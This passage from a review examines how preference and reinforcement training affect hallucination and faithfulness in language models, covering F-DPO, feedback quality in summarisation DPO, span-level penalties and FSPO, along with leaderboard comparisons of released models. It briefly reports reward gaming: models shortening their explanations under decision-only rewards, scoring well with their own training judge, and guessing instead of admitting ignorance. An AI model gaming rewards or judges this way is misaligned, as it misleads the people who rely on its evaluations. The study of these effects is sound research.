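A second approach changes human or model preferences only where they conflict with the facts. Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026) call their version F-DPO in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*. F-DPO concerns open-domain factuality, since the prompts are general requests without a source text.

The method starts with Skywork, a public collection of about 80,000 preference pairs. GPT-4o-mini labels each response $h = 0$ if it is factual and $h = 1$ if it contains any false, unsupported or unverifiable claim. The researchers also use a language model to insert two or three plausible errors into correct answers, which adds pairs that differ clearly in factuality.

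F-DPO then swaps the responses in any pair where the preferred one is labelled as hallucinated and the rejected one as factual. If a rater had preferred summary B, with its invented complaints, to summary A, F-DPO would make A the preferred response. It leaves the order alone when both responses have the same label. The final set has 45,000 pairs, including 20,000 in which only the preferred response is factual.

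Training then minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(m - \lambda\,\Delta h)\big)\big], \qquad \Delta h = h_l - h_w$$

Here $m$ is the DPO margin, the amount by which training has raised the log probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. The labels $h_w$ and $h_l$ are for the preferred and rejected responses after swapping. When the labels match, $\Delta h = 0$ and the loss is the ordinary DPO loss. When only the rejected response is hallucinated, $\Delta h = 1$ and the model needs a margin of $\lambda$ to get the loss it would otherwise get at a margin of zero.

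Chaduvula and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 100, which makes this margin very large. Each update is scaled by $\sigma(-\beta(m - \lambda\Delta h))$. In ordinary DPO this factor starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the model learns the pair. With $\beta = 0.1$, for example, the extra margin raises the starting value to 0.99995, and it returns to 0.5 only when the preferred response's relative odds have grown by a factor of $e^{100}$. In practice, F-DPO updates on these pairs at almost full strength throughout training. All of these pairs get the same margin, because the binary labels don't record whether an answer has one wrong date or is false throughout.

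The table shows the share of responses that scored below 5 out of 10 for factuality, which the researchers count as hallucinated. All the models had already gone through instruction tuning or further post-training.

| Model | Before | Ordinary DPO | DPO with swapped pairs | F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 3.6% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 28.0% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 17.6% | 8.2% |
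| Llama 3 8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 26.0% | 15.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.4% | 6.8% |

Swapping the misordered pairs is the cleanest test of whether DPO itself is at fault, because it leaves the loss function unchanged. Ordinary DPO increased hallucination in four of these five models, and swapping removed the increase in all four, apart from 0.2 points in Llama 3. Most of the further improvement came from the margin. Two more models had no swapping-only test. In one of them, Gemma 2 2B, the hallucination rate rose from 9.8% to 11.6% under F-DPO, contrary to the claim that F-DPO consistently beats the starting model.

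The size of the improvement is less certain, because GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training data and scored the outputs. Its scores had a 0.8 correlation with human judgements on a sample, but they also reflect more than factual accuracy. In one example, GPT-4o-mini gave 1 out of 10 to a response that agreed to help break an agency's encryption, and 9 to one that declined on legal and ethical grounds. Some of the measured reduction in hallucination may therefore come from the trained model refusing more harmful requests.

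Results on other prompts are mixed. Qwen3-8B had the largest absolute reduction in hallucination rate on the held-out Skywork prompts, but its rate rose from 1.7% to 3.0% on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions. On the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, which does not depend on GPT-4o-mini, Qwen2.5-14B scored 50.0% before training, 47.2% after ordinary DPO and 58.5% after F-DPO.

### The quality of model feedback

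Song, Yun and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Summarize from LLM-generated Feedback*, varied the feedback but kept the training method (DPO) and the number of preference pairs fixed. They collected 13 models' summaries of news, medical papers, meetings and other texts, had language models score them, and built 92,000 pairs from each set of scores. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct separately on each set of pairs. People rated each resulting model's summaries of 70 documents.

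| Feedback used for DPO | Correlation of feedback with people's scores | Faithfulness | Completeness | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.902 | 0.636 | 0.784 |
| One overall score, from Llama 3 8B | 0.36 | 0.868 | 0.669 | 0.826 |
| One overall score, from Llama 3 70B | 0.47 | 0.947 | 0.675 | 0.840 |
| Three scores, from Llama 3 70B | 0.59 | 0.925 | 0.664 | 0.869 |
| Three scores from checks of each sentence and key fact, by Llama 3 70B | 0.65 | 0.980 | 0.697 | 0.959 |

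DPO made the model less faithful with the weakest feedback and more faithful with the other three kinds. Asking for three scores instead of one did not improve faithfulness, but detailed checking did, probably because it distinguished between summaries that the coarser scores rated almost equally. With coarse scores, most rejected summaries came from older, weaker models, so the preference pairs contained little information about the errors good summarisers make.

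By automatic scores, training for one quality sometimes lowered another. Training on pairs chosen for faithfulness alone raised faithfulness from 0.864 to 0.942 and left completeness almost unchanged. Pairs chosen for completeness lowered faithfulness to 0.846, which fits the suspicion that rewarding detail encourages unsupported claims. Pairs chosen for conciseness cut completeness from 0.583 to 0.493. Choosing pairs by the average of all three scores improved all three qualities, although faithfulness rose slightly less than when it was the only target.

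Supervised fine-tuning was less effective than DPO with the same feedback. When Song and colleagues trained the model to imitate the best-scoring summary of each document, faithfulness reached 0.894, compared with 0.931 for DPO. Completeness fell, and the model copied more from its sources. Training it to imitate the datasets' human-written summaries instead lowered faithfulness to 0.774.

The choice of preference method mattered too. PPO with a reward model trained on the detailed feedback lowered faithfulness to 0.842. The PPO runs used a different setup. Song and colleagues attribute the drop to the reward model, which started from the 8B model and had to predict scores that the 70B model had produced by careful checking. Accurate feedback may not be enough if the reward model loses much of the information in it.

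*TrueBrief* created unfaithful summaries for training, so it didn't need to score real ones. It replaced names and other entities in reference summaries with false ones, and had a language model paraphrase some sentences and add unsupported information. It then used DPO to train small Qwen2.5 models to prefer the original summaries over the altered ones.

DPO's benefit over supervised fine-tuning was modest and disappeared in the larger models. In the model with 0.5 billion parameters, faithfulness was 0.72 before training, 0.73 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.77 after DPO. Both methods raised it from 0.91 to 0.93 in the 3-billion-parameter model and from 0.95 to 0.96, close to the maximum, in the 7-billion-parameter model. GPT-4o produced these scores and also determined which checkpoint to keep, though on separate validation data.

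The kind of corruption mattered about as much as the method. With false entities alone, the smallest model ended at 0.71, slightly below where it started. Adding one unsupported paraphrase per summary gave the best result, 0.77, while heavier rewriting did worse. *TrueBrief* suggests that heavy rewriting makes the bad summaries recognisable by their style, so the model can learn the style difference without learning to check facts. But the standard deviation for DPO at this size was 0.04, so some of these differences could be noise.

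### Penalising the unfaithful words

A preference pair labels a whole summary as worse even if only two words are wrong. *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) instead used GPT-4o to mark the unfaithful phrases in about 112,000 summaries written by four small models. The baseline learned only from the summaries with no marked phrases. Two of the paper's three methods also lowered the probability of each marked token.

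If $p$ is the model's probability for a marked token and $\epsilon$ is the weight on bad examples, *gradient ascent* adds $\epsilon \log p$ to the loss and *unlikelihood training* adds $-\epsilon \log(1-p)$. Both terms fall as the token becomes less likely. Their slopes with respect to $\log p$ are $\epsilon$ and $\epsilon\,p/(1-p)$. The slopes are equal at $p = 0.5$, but at $p = 0.01$ the unlikelihood slope is about a hundred times smaller. Gradient ascent therefore keeps pushing just as hard against tokens the model has almost stopped using, which would explain why it worked only at a very small weight (0.01) and eventually left the model unable to write coherent text. Unlikelihood training consistently improved results at weights up to 0.7.

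The third method, *task vector negation*, fine-tunes one copy of the model on faithful summaries and another on unfaithful ones. It then adds a fraction of the first copy's parameter changes to the original model and subtracts a fraction of the second's.

When GPT-4o scored Llama 3.1 8B's summaries of chat conversations for consistency, the average rose from 4.58 out of 5 to 4.64 with gradient ascent, 4.75 with unlikelihood training and 4.76 with task vector negation. AlignScore, a separate automatic measure, rose from 0.900 to 0.918, 0.918 and 0.928 respectively. These gains are small, but they come on top of fine-tuning on faithful summaries, so training on marked errors seems to improve faithfulness beyond what good examples alone achieve. Huang and colleagues did not compare their methods with DPO.

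### Abstention and reasoning steps

Right-or-wrong rewards encourage guessing, and the experiment in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* suggests that giving some credit for "I don't know" reduces it. In *PretrainRL*, Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026) object that abstaining hides a gap in knowledge without filling it, and that models can learn to abstain too often. They used DPO to teach base models individual facts, with each model's own likely mistakes as the rejected answers. On its own, DPO lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy on questions about obscure facts from 16.3% to 13.1%. DPO rewards only the difference in probability between two answers, so a model can satisfy it by making the wrong answer less likely without making the right one more likely. Adding ordinary next-word training on the correct statements raised accuracy to 48.6%, compared with 38.5% for next-word training alone.

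Another remedy for rewards that only judge whether the answer is right is to check the reasoning too. *The Hallucination Dilemma* (Li and Ng, 2025) does this with a method called FSPO. The model answers questions about Wikipedia passages, and HHEM, the small hallucination detector behind Vectara's leaderboard, compares each sentence of its reasoning with the passages. A supported sentence scores 1, a contradicted one −1 and a neutral one 0. FSPO adds the average of these scores to the usual reward for a correct answer.

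The underlying algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several answers to a question and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. FSPO reverses this update for individual sentences where the two signals conflict, so a false sentence in a good answer becomes less likely and a supported sentence in a bad answer becomes more likely. This also lets the model learn when every sampled answer is wrong and the answer reward is therefore the same for all of them.

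After training on 2,000 such questions and 8,000 mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-7B gave truthful answers to 58.4% of TruthfulQA questions, up from 38.2% for the base model. Its accuracy on GSM8K rose from 65.2% to 89.5%. These gains combine the effects of ordinary reinforcement learning and sentence checking. FSPO also did better on both mathematics and hallucination tests than a version Li and Ng trained without the sentence checks, with responses of similar length. They tested the method on reasoning and short answers, so it is unclear whether it would help with summaries, where HHEM misses many subtle errors.

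Rewarding only the final answer can make written reasoning less faithful to a document in the prompt. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) trained models at Meta to read a policy and a post, explain their reasoning and decide whether the post broke the policy. When the models were rewarded for the right decision, their explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50.

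The Meta team tracked two kinds of hallucination. "Instruction hallucination" meant inventing or misreading instructions, and "factuality hallucination" meant departing from the policy in the prompt, which is closer to unfaithfulness as defined here. Applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model worsened instruction hallucination. Supervised fine-tuning first prevented this but led to more factuality hallucination, as the model wrote orderly explanations that supported the right decision without following from the policy. In some runs, measured factuality errors fell during training, but the team attributes this largely to shorter explanations with fewer statements to check.

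Adding rewards for format, length and reasoning quality, scored by a language model or by people, improved the decisions. On one task, Qwen3 8B's F1 score rose from 0.49 with rewards for accuracy and format to 0.61 with all four rewards. The team does not report hallucination rates for these runs, so the better decisions are only indirect evidence that the explanations became more faithful.

### Scores from training judges and separate judges

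A model can learn to score well with the judge used to train it, so a separate judge gives better evidence of improvement. Where possible, the table compares scores from both judges before and after training. Dashes mark measures missing from the main results.

| Study and model | Judge used in training | Separate judge | Coverage | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roit and colleagues, T5 11B, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 64% → 95% supported | 27% → 57% (people) | Salience 62% → 78% | 21.7 → 17.7 tokens |
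| Chaduvula and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | 42.4% → 8.4% hallucinated | – | – | – |
| *TrueBrief*, Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.72 → 0.77 (GPT-4o, which chose the checkpoint) | – | 2.57 → 2.66 out of 5 | – |
| Song and colleagues, Llama 3 8B, detailed feedback | 0.864 → 0.931 (a large Llama 3 model) | 0.902 → 0.980 (people) | 0.636 → 0.697 | – |
| Huang and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B, unlikelihood | 4.58 → 4.75 out of 5 | 0.900 → 0.918 (AlignScore) | – | – |
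| Li and Ng, Qwen2.5-7B | – | 38.2% → 58.4% truthful | – | Similar to ordinary GRPO |
| Liu and colleagues at Meta, decision reward only | None: the reward checked only the decision | Curves only (Gemini 2.5 Pro and HHEM) | – | About 250 → under 50 words |

When a study reports results from both kinds of judge, both show that faithfulness improved. The human ratings from Roit and colleagues and Song and colleagues are the strongest evidence. Coverage also rose in both experiments, so greater faithfulness did not require leaving out more of the important content.

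The missing lengths matter most for F-DPO. It classifies each response as a whole, so a model could lower its hallucination rate considerably just by writing less. Song et al. and *TrueBrief* measure the share of sentences or claims that are faithful, which does not automatically rise when a summary gets shorter.

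## Comparisons of released models and deployed assistants

The experiments described so far changed one part of a model's training and kept the rest as constant as possible. Outsiders can only compare finished products. Two released models usually differ in pretraining data, size and post-training, and some assistants also search the web before they answer. Leading laboratories seldom publish base versions of their models for comparison. Comparing a GPT model with a Gemini model therefore gives good evidence of how their outputs differ now, but weak evidence of which training stage caused the difference.

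### Base and tuned versions of open models

Developers of open models often release a base version and a tuned one, and comparing the two at least holds pretraining constant. In *The Hallucinations Leaderboard*, Hong, Gema and colleagues (2024) tested 20 open models on 15 tasks. They averaged nine tasks into a faithfulness score and six into a factuality score, both out of 100. The table shows how seven tuned models differed from their base versions.

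| Base model | Tuned version | Change in faithfulness score | Change in factuality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 7B Chat | +0.8 | +2.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | Vicuna 7B | −0.8 | +11.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 13B Chat | +2.6 | +0.1 |
| Mistral 7B | Mistral 7B Instruct | +4.6 | −4.7 |
| Mistral 7B | Zephyr 7B | −2.5 | −0.3 |
| Mistral 7B | OpenHermes 2.5 | +5.3 | +2.0 |
| Falcon 7B | Falcon 7B Instruct | +0.8 | −2.8 |

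Hong and colleagues conclude that tuning makes models more faithful but may make them somewhat less factual. Faithfulness rose in five of the seven models, but only two of those five, Mistral Instruct and Falcon Instruct, lost factuality. The three models built on Mistral 7B each changed differently, so post-training data and method seem to matter more than whether a model has been post-trained at all.

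The faithfulness score is also an imprecise measure of faithfulness. It includes tests of whether a model follows instructions, such as keeping to a length limit, and it grades summaries by ROUGE-L, which does not compare them with the article. Mistral Instruct's gain came mainly from these two groups of tasks. The base models had to summarise without any examples in the prompt, a condition in which GPT-3 had also done badly.

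In an appendix, Hong and colleagues scored the summaries with FactKB, a classifier that checks for factual errors. The table lists the scores before and after tuning.

| Model | XSum, base → tuned | CNN/DailyMail, base → tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 80.8 → 47.6 | 89.8 → 84.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | 77.3 → 49.2 | 96.3 → 91.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 31.6 → 49.3 | 95.6 → 98.6 |
| Falcon 7B | 39.6 → 67.5 | 95.6 → 94.9 |

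On XSum, tuning seems to have harmed Llama and helped Mistral and Falcon. But the tuned Llama and Mistral models all scored within two points of each other, so the opposite effects come almost entirely from differences between the base models' scores. Those scores are hard to interpret because a base model could score well by repeating a sentence from the article, and Hong and colleagues suspect that some outputs stated facts related to the article without summarising it. They left FactKB out of their main results because the larger Llama scored lower than the smaller one, which didn't fit their other findings.

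An average can also hide changes in opposite directions. When Hong and colleagues varied the wording of the prompts, Llama 2 7B answered 27% of Natural Questions correctly and its Chat version 23%. On TruthfulQA, the Chat version scored higher, at 45% against 39%. The RLHF stage likewise raised InstructGPT's TruthfulQA score but increased its closed-domain hallucination. Across all the tasks Hong and colleagues tested, results were more similar within a model family than among tuned models or among base models. Pretraining may therefore explain more of the differences between released models than post-training does.

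Li and Ng report results for a newer pair, Qwen2.5-7B and its Instruct version. The tuned model solved more school mathematics problems (73.2% of GSM8K, up from 65.2%) but did slightly worse on TruthfulQA (36.7%, down from 38.2%). Its score on HalluQA, a similar test in Chinese, fell from 39.5% to 32.0%. None of these tests gives the model a source text, so they measure factuality rather than faithfulness.

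### Models trained to reason at length

Li and Ng mainly compared ordinary tuned models with models trained to write out long chains of reasoning. They tested six pairs and concluded that reinforcement learning for reasoning makes hallucination significantly more common. The table shows three of those pairs, along with GPT-4o and OpenAI's reasoning model o1, which they tested separately. Higher scores are better.

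| Without → with reasoning training | TruthfulQA | HaluEval-QA | HalluQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 53.0% → 45.2% | 70.6% → 51.8% | 59.1% → 51.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct → R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 36.7% → 6.9% | 38.4% → 11.6% | 32.0% → 3.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct → R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 26.4% → 8.8% | 36.7% → 14.6% | 12.2% → 4.6% |
| GPT-4o → o1 | 59.0% → 62.4% | 62.6% → 70.2% | 53.1% → 56.0% |

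The largest drops are in the "distilled" models, which DeepSeek trained without reinforcement learning, using supervised fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples of reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. Four of the six pairs use a distilled model. The distilled models' poor results fit the argument that imitating answers beyond a model's own knowledge teaches it to make things up, but they are not evidence about reinforcement learning.

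Some of the scores are also too low to measure knowledge alone. In HaluEval-QA, the model chooses the correct answer from two candidates, so random choice would score 50%. A model that scores 11.6% must either systematically choose the wrong answer or often fail to give a usable reply. Even Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored below chance. If long reasoning sometimes ended without a clear choice, the test would count a formatting failure as a hallucination.

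The remaining evidence that reinforcement learning is harmful comes from DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the Qwen team. Li and Ng read 200 questions that R1 had missed and V3 had answered correctly, and found that most of the errors came from false steps in R1's reasoning. The sample helps explain those failures, but it leaves out questions that R1 answered correctly because of its reasoning. OpenAI's pair of models shows the opposite effect on all three tests, but these models too differ from each other in unknown ways besides reasoning training.

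Li and Ng also offer a theoretical explanation. Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability $p$ and earns a reward of 1 only when it does. In their simplified analysis, the variance of a training update, relative to the square of its average, is

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{p^2} = \frac{1-p}{p}$$

This ratio is 1 when the model is right half the time and 99 when it is right 1% of the time, so learning is very noisy on hard questions. The model also has to keep producing varied answers to find one that earns a reward, and many of those will be false. If it always gives the same wrong answer, it gets no reward and so no signal to change. These problems could explain why training fails to remove false answers, but they explain less well why a model would give more of them after training than before.

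### Summaries scored against their source

A model can be worse at recalling facts and still report a document accurately. Vectara's public hallucination leaderboard tests how accurately models summarize documents. The top models' scores on the old version had bunched together, so Vectara rebuilt it around the time Google released Gemini 3 Pro. The new version has more than 7,700 articles, up from 1,000, on subjects including law, medicine and finance. Some are as long as 32,000 tokens, and about half are complex texts such as technical manuals. The commercial version of HHEM, Vectara's hallucination detector, scores each summary from 0 to 1, and anything below 0.5 counts as a hallucination.

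Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, had the lowest rate at 3.3%, and DeepSeek-V3.2 also ranked near the top. Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 were all above 10%. These models are a generation or more behind those of late 2026, so the figures are a better guide to the pattern than to how current frontier models perform.

The pattern appears to support Li and Ng, since models known for reasoning did worse. Results differ on another leaderboard, FaithJudge, whose judge is given annotated examples. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) lists lower rates for Gemini 2.5 Pro (6.7%) and an updated DeepSeek-R1 (9.8%) than for GPT-4o (15.9%), Llama 3.3 70B (16.4%) and Qwen2.5-72B (20.7%). OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini (12.5%) was about level with GPT-4.1 (11.9%).

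The leaderboards use different articles and judges, and Tamber and colleagues, who describe the work behind both, say that automatic methods still struggle to identify hallucinations. The instructions may also matter, because Vectara's prompt forbids inference as well as outside knowledge. For example, the Norbeck article reports a bridge closure on 3 March and six weeks of work. A summary saying that the bridge should reopen in mid-April would break Vectara's rule, even though the arithmetic is right, because the article never gives that date. A model trained to reason may draw more such conclusions, but nobody has tested whether that accounts for the higher rates.

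Refusals affect the ranking too. Vectara left them out of the hallucination rate but ranked only models that summarised at least 95% of the articles. A model that refused 5% and hallucinated in 3.3% of the rest would fail on about 8% of all articles if refusals counted as failures. That is a large change at the top of the table, but it would not close the gap with Gemini 3 Pro.

### Questions answered from memory

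For the newest models, the most detailed figures concern factuality. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs a benchmark called AA-Omniscience with 3,000 open-ended questions, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The benchmark's "hallucination rate" has an unusual definition, which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives as

$$\frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{partial} + \text{not attempted}}$$

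The rate is the share of a model's failures in which it gave a wrong answer instead of a partial one or none. A rate of 50% therefore means that half of the model's failures were wrong answers, not that half of all its answers were false. A separate net score adds a point for each correct answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer and ignores the rest.

In October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. The table converts some of these rates into shares of all questions. The figures marked "about" are calculated from the published scores, which are rounded.

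| Model | Correct | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | about 2% | 4% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | about 5% | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | about 17% | 50% | 48 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | about 22% | about 69% | 46 |

Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon have the same net score, but Argon declined to answer more questions. Fable's shares of correct and wrong answers were each 20 percentage points higher than Argon's. Which model is better depends on the penalty for errors. If each wrong answer carried a 3-point penalty, which is what Kalai and colleagues' formula gives for a 75% confidence threshold, Argon would score about 42 and Fable about 2. With no penalty, Fable would score 20 points higher than Argon.

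All four models reason before answering, but their rates range from 4% to about 69%, so reasoning training evidently doesn't by itself determine whether a model guesses.

The hallucination rates also have not moved steadily in one direction. When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that even the best models gave barely more correct answers than wrong ones. The following April, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy up to then, 57%, but a hallucination rate of 86%. By September, the hallucination rate had fallen from 92% in GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% in GPT-6 Astra, without a loss of accuracy (Artificial Analysis, 2026). It then rose to 59% in GPT-6.2 Astra.

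A lower hallucination rate can come with lower accuracy, as it did in Google's models. Gemini 3.1 Pro had an accuracy of 55% and a hallucination rate of 50%, so it got about 22% of all questions wrong. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports an accuracy of 50% and a hallucination rate of 15% for the newer model, so it got 7% or 8% wrong. Per hundred questions, Argon gave about 15 fewer wrong answers and 5 fewer correct ones. Rewarding a model for admitting ignorance could produce this change, but so could other things, and the scores alone aren't enough to determine the cause.

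Argon's rate fell from 15% in that September test to 4% a month later, after Artificial Analysis removed questions that were too easy for current models. GPT-6 Astra's rate hardly changed, from 51% to 50%. Because the revision affected the two models so differently, comparisons across versions of the benchmark are unreliable.

Rates from different tests differ even more. OpenAI published its own hallucination rate for GPT-6 Astra at launch, and Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) found from archived copies that the figure changed from 4.2% to 2% within hours. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol changed from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers would reflect the models available to users. OpenAI's test and AA-Omniscience both found that GPT-6 Astra hallucinated less than its predecessor, but OpenAI's test put its rate at 2% and AA-Omniscience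 put it at about 50%. A hallucination rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which questions the test used and what the denominator was.

### Documents at work and answers about the news

Some newer tests examine whole pieces of work. Artificial Analysis runs one based on a benchmark from the legal AI company Harvey. It sets 120 tasks from 24 areas of legal practice and checks each finished document against the task's source files. A document with a material hallucination scores zero, even if it meets every other requirement. This scoring is closer than a sentence-level average to how a lawyer would judge a contract summary.

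Coverage can also get worse from one release to the next. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Sol scored 14 points lower than GPT-6.1 Sol on a question-answering test in its coding index, because the newer model more often left out key facts. A leaderboard based only on the number of false claims would not show this decline, and might even give the newer model a higher score.

Audits of assistants in ordinary use give much higher error rates than summary leaderboards. The European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, tested AI assistants on news in several languages and regions. The assistants misrepresented the content in 45% of cases, according to Voronoi, a site for data graphics. That is more than three times Gemini 3 Pro's rate on Vectara's leaderboard, but the tasks differ. Vectara gives the model one article and tells it to use nothing else, while an assistant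 answering a question about the news may have to find sources, judge which are current and combine them.

Suppose someone asks an assistant whether the Mill Street bridge is open, and its search returns only a January report that engineers have found rust but the bridge remains in use. If the assistant repeats this on 10 March, when the bridge is no longer in use, its answer is false even though it matches the report. An auditor would rightly count this as an error. A better search engine would have prevented it, but different post-training might not have. Search can help with factual questions generally, according to Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*, an AI-written summary of research on Google's FACTS benchmark. It also reports that the best models still got facts wrong about a third of the time.

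An audit could separate these causes if the auditors saved the documents the assistant retrieved. They could then check whether the answer matches those documents (faithfulness) and whether it is true (factuality). With an open model, they could also give the same documents to earlier checkpoints to see at which stage of training the misreporting began.
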